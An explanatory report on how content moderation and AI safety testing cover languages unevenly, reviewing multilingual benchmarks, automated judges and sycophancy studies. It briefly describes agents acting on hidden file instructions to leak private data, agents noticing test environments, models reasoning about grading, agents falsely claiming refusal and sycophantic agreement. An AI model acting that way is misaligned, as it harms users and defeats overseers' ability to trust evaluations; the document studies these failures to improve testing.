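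*Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites an internal document reporting that software for detecting terrorist content in Arabic was wrong 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. The figure is hard to interpret. If it means that 77% of flagged posts were innocent, the software might still have flagged only a small share of all innocent posts, because terrorist content is rare.

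Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) explain in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* why such software can fail. Companies used to train a separate classifier for each language and type of harm. Many now adapt one large model trained mostly on English, which handles other languages by connecting their words to English ones. This saves money and can produce fluent text, but moderation often depends on local meanings. The Basque word for "dove", *uso*, can be a homophobic insult, and a model that associates doves with peace may miss the insult.

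Companies have little reason to fix this alone. Nicholas and Bhatia describe a free-rider problem in which good text in a low-resource language is expensive to collect, but every competitor can use it once it is public. Researchers also tend to study English, for which data and recognition are easier to get. Nicholas and Bhatia propose funding local groups of language experts. In Italy, the EVALITA event invites researchers to build datasets and compete on tasks such as detecting misogyny, and Google has used some of the results to improve its Italian moderation. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the technical gap may have narrowed, but these incentives remain.

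*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) recommends checking how often systems flag harmless text as well as how often they miss harmful text. A test that measures only missed harmful text could give an excellent score to a classifier that removes far too much in one dialect.

### What counting moderators can show

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. The platforms must also describe the moderators' qualifications and give indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. These reports can show that a language has almost no human moderators, but they don't have to cover Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi or Bengali, which are not official EU languages.

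Even a complete count of moderators would be hard to compare across languages. Hebrew has about 10 million speakers, according to L'Orient Today, and Arabic has around 400 million. At one moderator per 100,000 speakers, Hebrew would have 100 moderators and Arabic 4,000. But if only 5% of the Arabic moderators understood Palestinian Arabic and Meta assigned posts at random, 95% of Palestinian posts would go to someone who didn't understand the dialect. Sending those posts to the 200 moderators who did could help more than hiring another thousand.

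The number of people who speak a language is also a poor guide to moderators' workload, because speakers of one language may post more often or face more abuse than speakers of another. One moderator may work in several languages, and a large team may have only seconds for each post. A headcount therefore measures Meta's capacity to review posts in a language, not the share it reviews or how often its reviewers are right.

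### Language in the Oversight Board's own cases

Thin cover for a language does not necessarily lead to worse decisions at every stage. *Platform Oversight in Practice*, a study of the Oversight Board's cases, appeared in September 2026 in the same journal as Mustafa and Wu's review. According to its subtitle, which gives the main finding, language shapes procedure, not outcome. This is evidence that users of less well-served languages do not have to lose more often just because the process treats their cases differently.

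However, the result covers the most closely reviewed decisions in Meta's system. The Board selects a few cases and can spend weeks on each, with translations and expert advice, while ordinary reviewers have much less time and context. The Board also sees only disputes that somebody has brought to it, which leaves out users who never appealed. BSR found that in 2021, when Meta wrongly removed a post and the user did not appeal, the strike stayed on the account.

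## Which languages AI safety research and pre-release tests cover

Much of the safety checking of language models happens before release, when researchers build tests and developers run them. Most of this work focuses on English.

### Safety papers by language

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) measured the language imbalance in academic work. They collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading scholarly society for language technology. They discarded 28% as off-topic and recorded which languages the rest studied.

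Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language. Other languages mostly appeared in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages and had little room to examine any one of them. Every paper on other languages named the language it studied, but half of the English-only papers did not, so a reader could easily mistake their results for findings about language models in general.

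English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers that covered another language rose from 1 to 35. The gap widened from 5 papers to 83, largely because the whole field grew. The share of papers that covered another language rose slightly, from 19% in 2020–22 to 23% in 2024.

The count could understate or overstate the dominance of English. Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they considered them the most linguistically diverse in the field, so English may dominate even more elsewhere. But their keyword search would miss a paper on Arabic hate speech that never uses the word "safety".

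*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies whose datasets covered 111 languages. Apart from English, the most common were Chinese, French and Italian. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the best-resourced languages, and 8% included a language with almost no digital text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) found that many African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages in other multilingual regions.

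Testing AI systems in a language does not ensure that anyone fixes the failures found. Only 11 of the 43 studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed proposed a way to reduce such failures.

### What translated tests miss

Mustafa and Wu examined how researchers built 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Eight consist entirely of material from native speakers, two of translations from English, and two of computer-generated text. The other 25 combine these kinds of material. A mixed benchmark may still depend heavily on English. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, takes 77% of its training data from machine translations of English sources.

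Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Researchers therefore know how to collect native material in these languages, but they have used it more to test models' abilities than their safety.

Translation can change the harmful content that a test needs to preserve. SafetyBench, a benchmark, switched to another translation service after ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe material and sometimes altered unsafe answers. Ordinary translation errors are also common. LinguaSafe cut the error rate in its Bengali translations from 71% to 12%, but only by having a language model rewrite the text and people refine it.

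Even an accurately translated prompt may test for the wrong thing. In the government institutes' joint exercise, some prompts asked for copyrighted text by T. S. Eliot. Vij and colleagues report that the Cantonese reviewer, who worked in Canada, pointed out that supplying the text would break no Canadian law because Eliot's copyright had expired there. A translated test also lacks any harms that were missing from the English original. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian languages, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the national philosophy.

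Translated prompts also tend to use formal language. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks did not account for dialects or language mixing, although many users write that way every day.

A weak test can make a model look much safer than a demanding one does. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers in 53% of attempts on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built partly around Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu take this as evidence that tests need local knowledge. They may be right, but the FLAMES prompts were also written to push the model harder toward unsafe answers, so the cultural content may explain only part of the difference.

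Native material also has faults. About two thirds of the 110 people who wrote prompts for AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, came from Egypt. But a small language can have well-made tests. In a set of hate speech datasets, annotators agreed more in Bodo, a language of northeast India, than in English (0.63 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### What developers report

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Yong and colleagues found 24 models with system cards among the leaders on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Twenty supported many languages, but the system cards of only five described both safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. This count covers models from 2025 or earlier. Companies may also run tests that they don't report, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of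 those tests.

Listing the languages a model supports is not standard practice among developers, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites the French company Mistral, which claims support for only a handful of languages although speakers of many others rely on its models. A developer that tests only its officially supported languages would miss those users.

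The AI industry acknowledges this gap, which it has little reason to exaggerate. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few widely resourced ones. English dominates even more in tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

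### The institutes' test of chatbots

The institutes' joint exercise, first published in 2025, covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards or instructions. Both models date from 2024, so the exercise is now more useful for understanding testing methods than current chatbots.

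Even an exercise designed to compare languages covered them unevenly. The Cantonese test used only 148 prompts and the Farsi test 248. Neither included the jailbreaking prompts, on which the models generally did worst, so a direct comparison with the other languages would make the models look safer in Cantonese and Farsi than they may be.

Human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. English answers were not always the safest, and they were worse on privacy than answers in the other languages.

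The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to another 42% in Mandarin. One answered 35% of the Farsi prompts in English. The results for these prompts show how the models handle Cantonese or Farsi questions, but show little about how safely they write in either language.

An automated judge graded every answer, and people then checked its verdicts. Vij and colleagues report how often they disagreed:

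| Language | Disagreement between judge and reviewers |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Japanese did worst and Swahili was among the best, so the ranking does not simply follow how much digital text each language has. With so few reviewers per language, one strict reviewer could have changed a language's rate. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them, so the Cantonese and Farsi figures probably look better than they should.

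In 3% of cases, the French team disagreed with the judge about whether an answer was acceptable, and in 8% they disagreed about whether it counted as a refusal. The French figure in the table may therefore mostly reflect disagreements about refusals, which are less serious than missed harmful answers.

### Agents and misaligned conduct

The institutes then tested two agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested in nine languages, having dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Reviewers passed an average of 46% of one agent's attempts and 23% of the other's, with no consistent pattern across languages.

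These tests were harder to translate because the institutes also had to translate about 130 simulated tools for each language. If they changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. A low score might then reflect a translation error instead of unsafe behaviour. The institutes' international network has since published a guide to best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026).

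Most multilingual tests check only whether a model will go along with a harmful request. This exercise also included tasks in which the user wanted something harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. In other tasks, several contacts shared a name and the agent needed to ask which one the user meant.

None of these tasks was designed to catch an agent deceiving its user. The closest measure was whether an agent's reasoning, actions and final answer matched. An agent would fail this check if it carried out a harmful task and then said it had refused, but it could just as easily fail because it was confused. At least 84% of outputs passed in every combination of language and model.

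Seah and colleagues counted how often an agent seemed to realise that its environment was simulated, but only in English, where it happened at least seven times. This matters because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Without counts in the other languages, nobody can tell whether agents recognised the simulation more or less often there.

Developers treat misaligned conduct as a separate risk. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. In the card, OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. This warning also applies to languages in which a model has not been tested.

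Multilingual research has mostly not covered this kind of conduct. Krasnodębska and colleagues' taxonomy, based on earlier studies, includes fraud and disinformation but has no category for models that hide their actions from their developers.

| Evidence | Harmful requests | Deception and other misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on 24 leading models (Yong and colleagues) | Five reported safety training and adversarial tests in several languages | Not reported separately |
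| 43 multilingual studies (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | 111 languages in the datasets | No category for hiding actions from developers |
| Institutes' chatbot exercise (Vij and colleagues) | Ten languages | Not reported |
| Institutes' agent exercise (Seah and colleagues) | Nine languages | Unsafe conduct on harmless tasks in nine languages; no dedicated deception test reported |

### How a weak judge makes oversight look adequate

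Much of the testing outside English relies on automated judges. Of the 42 studies whose evaluation methods Krasnodębska and colleagues classified, 26 used only automated evaluation and four used only human evaluation. Peppin and colleagues expect automated judges to be less reliable in low-resource languages, because there is less data to train them on and researchers have tested them less in those languages.

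In the agent exercise, one judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language. The rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The less accurate judge supports only English, according to its developer. Both judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but they were stricter in Mandarin. A weak judge can therefore make a system look either safer or less safe in a language than it is.

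A judge can miss most failures and still agree with people on most answers. The Farsi reviewer in the chatbot exercise examined 496 answers and found 21 that were unacceptable although the English versions were fine, and another six that were as unacceptable as the English versions. The judge passed all 21, so it missed at least 78% of the 27 failures. If it caught the other six and raised no false alarms, it would have put the failure rate at 1.2% instead of 5.4%. Yet its overall disagreement rate in Farsi was only 8.9%, because most answers were acceptable and easy to grade.

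A simple formula shows how this distorts comparisons between languages. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The judge will report a failure rate of

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of English prompts and 15% of Swahili ones. The judge catches 90% of the English failures but only 30% of the Swahili ones, and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers in both languages. The measured failure rate would be 6.4% in English and 6.2% in Swahili, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the chatbot is slightly safer in Swahili.

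Grading more answers would make the estimate more precise without making it accurate. With 10,000 Swahili answers, the 95% margin of error would be about half a percentage point either way. A list of tests would also show equal coverage, with 10,000 answers graded in each language.

People who read the language can correct the estimate by measuring the judge's mistakes on a sample. Rearranging the formula gives

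*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

which recovers the true Swahili rate of 15%. But the correction is fragile when the judge is weak, because the denominator is small. If the reviewers put *f* at 1% or 3% instead of 2%, the estimate becomes about 18% or 12%. A better judge would make the result less sensitive to such mistakes.

### The case for testing mainly in widely used languages

Nobody can test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in depth. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers test a group of priority languages fully, test others at a basic level, and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. Developers would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, local threats, and variety of scripts and language families. Like other risk-based sampling, this assigns a limited number of reviewers to the languages where they can protect the most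 people.

The argument is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the language. Someone who speaks only English can run a harmful request through a translation program and translate the answer back, so a safety gap in Zulu could endanger people who don't speak it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this and recommends that jailbreak tests cover more languages than other tests.

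Cost is a stronger objection to some tests than to others. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals earned $19–54 an hour adapting prompts for one multilingual benchmark. Reviewers would need to check 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000. At the same hourly rates and three minutes per answer, this would cost about $2,900–8,100 per language, or roughly $140,000–400,000 per round for fifty languages, before recruitment, management and second opinions. A large developer could afford this for major releases, but university researchers might not be able to.

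Finding people to do this work may be harder than paying them. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset for 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Peppin and colleagues report that power outages cut short some online meetings of Aya, a volunteer project to build multilingual data. Its 35 Burmese volunteers had to withdraw when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

Tests for weapons risks are harder still. A reviewer must know both the language and, for example, enough biology to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Every extra translator or translation service also increases the risk that dangerous material will leak, and export controls may prevent a developer from sharing it with experts abroad. These are good reasons to keep such tests small, but they don't apply to most tests about shoplifting or fraud.

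Translation sometimes saves money without much loss of accuracy. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which translating text into English and then classifying it for toxicity worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. A developer could use this method for a first pass and have native speakers check a sample, including answers the classifier labeled safe.

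The Frontier Model Forum also recommends validating automated judges separately in each language before relying on them. This needs fewer human reviews than grading every answer by hand, but a small random sample may not be enough. If 5% of answers are failures, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15. If the judge caught about half of those, its true detection rate could be roughly 25% to 75%. Adding jailbreak prompts would give reviewers more failures, but they would then learn more about how the judge handles deliberate attacks than about how it handles everyday questions.

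## How chatbot safety failures vary by language

Chatbots often perform worse in other languages than in English, but the gap varies widely between tasks and models, and some models are least safe in English. Languages that get little review often also have little text for models to learn from, so measuring the gap does not show what causes it.

### Election answers in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) compared how six chatbots answered questions about American elections in English and Spanish. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni conducted the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 questions that a voter might ask and five leading questions that contained a false or misleading claim. In June 2026 they asked each chatbot every question once in each language, producing 2,400 answers.

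Seven analysts checked the chatbots' answers to the voters' questions against reference answers from official sources. In English, 71% of the chatbots' answers were accurate, current and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish, but GPT-5.5 fell only from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. The share of outdated or false answers was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish.

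Most of the gap came from omissions. Spanish answers were more likely than English ones to get the main point right but leave out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification, which can still cause someone to lose their vote. On the simple question of whether a person could vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

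The chatbots refuted false claims almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). Journalists and fact-checkers had already covered many of these claims, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that chatbots may do worse with new or local rumours.

A shortage of text probably does not explain the Spanish gap, because Spanish is one of the best-resourced languages. The chatbots may instead have searched the web less often in Spanish. About 3% of English answers to the leading questions linked to no sources, compared with one in six Spanish answers. Answers to voters' questions were also much more likely to be incomplete when they cited no sources. A developer could have noticed this difference by comparing the two languages, so the result is consistent with the idea that thin review lets failures persist. But the Institute did not examine how developers had tested either language.

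The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and the researchers asked each chatbot each question only once. They also chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They tested five of the six chatbots through programming interfaces, which may lack some of the consumer products' safeguards.

### Questions about the Iran war in Persian

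Chatbots had broader problems in Persian (Farsi), according to *Lost in Translation* by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism. In March 2026, ADL researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, each ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL reports 800 responses, although this design would produce 640.

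On all four platforms, the English answers were more complete, more current and clearer in rejecting antisemitic claims. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers contained none. Gemini's English answers mentioned American casualties in the war, while its Persian answers discussed American involvement as a future possibility.

ADL gives no failure rates, so readers cannot compare the size of the Persian gap with that of the Spanish one. Its researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker reviewed a sample of only 20. They also applied what they call a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, which some Persian speakers might dispute, but the missing sources and outdated facts are failures under any framework.

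ADL attributes the gap partly to Persian training text, which is scarcer than English text and more often repeats antisemitic ideas than challenges them. It also suggests that Persian-speaking annotators may overlook an insult common in everyday speech. If so, hiring more Persian-speaking reviewers would not be enough, because they would also need to know which failures to look for.

### Agreement with mistaken users

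Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user's view is mistaken or harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six openly available models and 38 languages, using 1.1 million test items.

The models did not write any answers. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and another that disagreed or refused. They then calculated which reply the model considered more probable, averaging over tokens (the word fragments that models process) so that a longer reply would not lose merely because of its length. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply won:

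| Model | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were most sycophantic in the last group, which consists of five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Sycophancy rose about as much on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. In Qwen, for example, the gap between the first and last groups was 19.8 points for topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 points for neutral topics such as entertainment. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives speakers of these languages no extra protection on dangerous topics, where they most need it.

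They also argue that their method separates misalignment from weak language ability, because the models did not have to write fluent Khmer, but the models still had to read it. A model that understood neither reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time, provided nothing else in the wording favoured it. Mistral's rise from 28% to 57% could therefore mean that it had become more sycophantic or that it was close to guessing. Guessing would also affect dangerous and harmless topics equally.

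Several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Guessing alone does not explain these rates, but a model that reads a language poorly might still favour one reply because it contains more familiar word fragments. The study included only models with up to 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so its rates do not describe the largest commercial chatbots.

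### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A high failure rate could mean that a model is generally unsafe, that the prompts are hard for every model, or that something goes wrong in one language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these possibilities with item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the study, chatbots took the place of students, and safe answers counted as correct.

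The researchers tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly smaller and cheaper versions. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. An automated judge graded the responses. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and agreed with its verdicts 93% and 97% of the time. Native speakers helped check three of the languages, but the team relied on Google Translate for the others.

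The statistical model estimates four main quantities:

- the configuration's overall robustness, or its general tendency to answer safely
- the difficulty of the prompt, measured in English
- the general difficulty of the language
- the specific gap, or the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language

To find the chance of a safe answer, subtract the three difficulties from the robustness to get a score *x*. The chance is then

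1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Suppose a chatbot with a robustness of 3 is asked for help with a theft, a request with a difficulty of 1. In English the other two quantities are zero, so *x* is 2 and the chance of a safe answer is 88%. If Swahili has a general difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If this request also has a specific gap of 1.5 in Swahili, *x* is 0 and the chance falls to 50%. Most of the drop comes from the specific gap, so improving the chatbot's general handling of Swahili would leave most of the problem in place.

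The full model also allows each configuration to do better or worse in particular languages, and some prompts to separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than others.

If every prompt were harder in Swahili, the calculation could not distinguish an overall language effect from 315 separate prompt-specific gaps. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages as fixed points, and assumed that most prompt-specific gaps are close to zero unless the data show otherwise.

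The researchers tested this approach on simulated data with known answers. When half of the simulated prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the chosen fixed points were prompts with a gap, which is worse than picking at random. The method did much better when the simulation resembled the real data, with gaps in both directions, but the researchers had estimated that pattern using the same method. The estimates are useful for comparing prompts, but less reliable as exact measurements.

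Excluding the fixed points, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. The gaps tended to be larger for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for more abstract harms, such as discrimination. But language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation. Most of it was specific to individual prompts, so a spot check of a few dozen prompts could easily miss the worst failures.

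Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in specific gaps, but it mattered for some of the most extreme ones. In one case, the translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming it up. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. The sample is too small to show how often such mismatches cause failures.

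### Models that are least safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in any other language tested, including the low-resource ones. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. When the researchers counted each underlying model once, six of the 16 models were still least safe in English, so the large number of Grok configurations does not explain the pattern by itself.

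Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, which is the more familiar pattern.

The earlier *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced the XSafety benchmark and reported that four widely used models were less safe in every other language tested than in English. When Zhang and colleagues ran newer models on a sample of XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to their main test.

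The researchers also checked whether Grok only seemed safer in low-resource languages because it could not understand the requests, and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of its answers. Without those answers, Grok's failure rate was 22.3% in English and 12.5–16.1% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. But the test did not count needless refusals, and an automated rater classed 14% of the prompts as benign or mostly harmless, so some refusals that counted as safe may have been unhelpful.

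Some models are least safe in English, even though it gets the most safety research and testing, so more checking in a language does not always make a model safer there. Every developer faces the same shortage of written Javanese, but GPT models tended to be less safe in Javanese than in English, while Grok was safer in Javanese. This suggests that developers' choices matter as much as the supply of text. Zhang and colleagues do not know why the models differ, and they did not measure how much review each developer gave to each language.

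### Whether the problem begins in pretraining

Some researchers think the language gap begins in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. If the collection contains little Hausa, the model may not learn the language well enough for later safety training in Hausa to be effective.

The main experimental evidence is from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They first found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers 25–38% of the time in nine low-resource languages, compared with 0–2% in nine well-resourced ones. These figures are now history, but the researchers also trained a model themselves to look for the cause. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had received no safety training. They then trained it on examples of good answers, and afterwards on preferences between answers, translating the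 material from English into every language in the experiment. They also tested Meta's own safety-trained version. The average rates of harmful answers were:

| Version of Llama 2 | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| After training on example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| After further training on preferences | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
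| Meta's own safety-trained version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally unsafe in well-resourced and low-resource languages. Safety training then improved its safety much more in well-resourced languages, even when the researchers used the same material in every language. They conclude that the problem probably comes from the shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages. The model that predicted raters' choices picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in well-resourced languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

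However, the experiment did not test feedback from competent speakers. The researchers machine-translated all the material, and no human reviewer corrected the translations. Poor translations into Hausa or Igbo could have made the training less effective. Limited oversight might therefore partly explain the weak result, even though the result appears to rule it out as a cause.

Shen and colleagues also tried a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining in many languages. After the same training on example answers, its harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in well-resourced ones. Both rates were 2.4 points lower than before, so the gap remained 13.2 points. Pretraining on much more text might have a larger effect, but this comparison gives little support to the idea that pretraining causes the gap.

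The harmful rate also leaves out irrelevant answers, which hides a large difference in ability. Meta's version gave relevant answers to 90.8% of prompts in well-resourced languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these shares by the harmful rates suggests that about 32% of all answers were harmful in the first group and 21% in the second. Speakers of low-resource languages received fewer harmful answers overall because the model so often gave irrelevant ones. With GPT-4, however, about 27% of all answers in Igbo were harmful, far more than in any well-resourced language.

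Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, also argue that pretraining is the bottleneck. They reviewed 207 studies but ran no new experiment, and the same near-chance accuracy in predicting raters' choices is central to their case. They also argue that developers add safety measures for other languages later, with translated data, fewer raters and less adversarial testing. Both explanations could be true, because a developer that invests little in a language may collect little text in it and hire few people to check the results.

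### How models represent harm in different languages

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. A model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over harmful English prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones, and call the result the refusal direction. Models tend to refuse English requests whose numbers lie far along this direction.

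In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi produce the same signal as in English. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language, then measured how much of the English signal that difference contained. A score of 100% would mean it contained the whole English signal, 0% would mean it contained none, and a negative score would mean that harmful prompts shifted the numbers in the opposite direction from English.

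The researchers report scores for three small models in each of the four languages. For literal translations, 11 of the 12 scores were between −7.4% and 8.6%. The exception was Llama's Swahili score, at 27.3%. Mistral's Swahili score was −7.4%, so the result depends on the model as well as the language. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture changed the scores by only a few points, which suggests that unfamiliar cultural references were not the main problem.

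*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, but the two results may be compatible. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which follows the earlier study's procedure, counts a language as safety-aligned only if a model consistently refuses harmful prompts in it. The English refusal mechanism may work well in safety-aligned languages and poorly in Twi or Hausa.

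The low scores are consistent with English safety training failing to transfer, but they do not show the cause, which could be a lack of Hausa text in pretraining or of Hausa examples in safety training. Oppong and colleagues studied the models' internal numbers, not their answers, so a model could still refuse a request in Hausa through some other mechanism.

### Models built for particular languages

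The sycophancy study provides the closest evidence that targeted training can remove the gap. Its low-resource group included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Sarvam-M, which its developer built for Indian languages, was slightly less sycophantic in the low-resource group than in the well-resourced one. Gemma 3, which Google designed for wide multilingual use, was only 0.8 points more sycophantic in the low-resource group. The other four models had gaps of 7–25 points. A large gap is therefore not inevitable for languages with limited digital text.

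The improvement did not carry over to languages outside the developers' focus. Sarvam-M's sycophancy rate was 56.8% in the group that included Khmer and Lao, almost three times its rate in the low-resource group.

Shah and colleagues attribute much of this to how each model splits words into tokens. A model that breaks a Khmer word into many fragments may be less able to connect it with the ideas it learned during safety training. They call the comparison causal evidence, which is too strong. Developers who adapt a model to a language may improve its tokenization, pretraining text and safety examples together, and the study did not vary these separately.

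Another approach is to transfer safety from English after pretraining. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a method called MPO, which trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in low-resource languages as it does in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on questions in ten languages without supplying any model answers. These methods are attractive because, as Lemofouet and colleagues note, most safety training relies on large annotated datasets that do not exist for most languages. If the methods closed the gap without new pretraining text, they would show that scarce text is not an absolute barrier, but also that a developer can sometimes fix safety failures in a language without hiring many more people to rate answers in it.

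### Why failures arise and why they persist

Pretraining and ability may explain why a chatbot first fails in a language. Oversight matters more for whether the failure continues, because developers have to find a problem before they can fix it. The studies above mostly measured each model only once, so they cannot show whether developers fix failures in English faster than in other languages.

The case that weak oversight causes these failures is strongest in languages with plentiful text, such as Spanish. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from Russian and Chinese, which also have plentiful text. It reports an audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In both languages, more than half of the answers contained a false claim or failed to respond to the question, a higher rate than in English.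 But propaganda in the available sources could also cause such failures, and extra reviewers might not be able to remove it.

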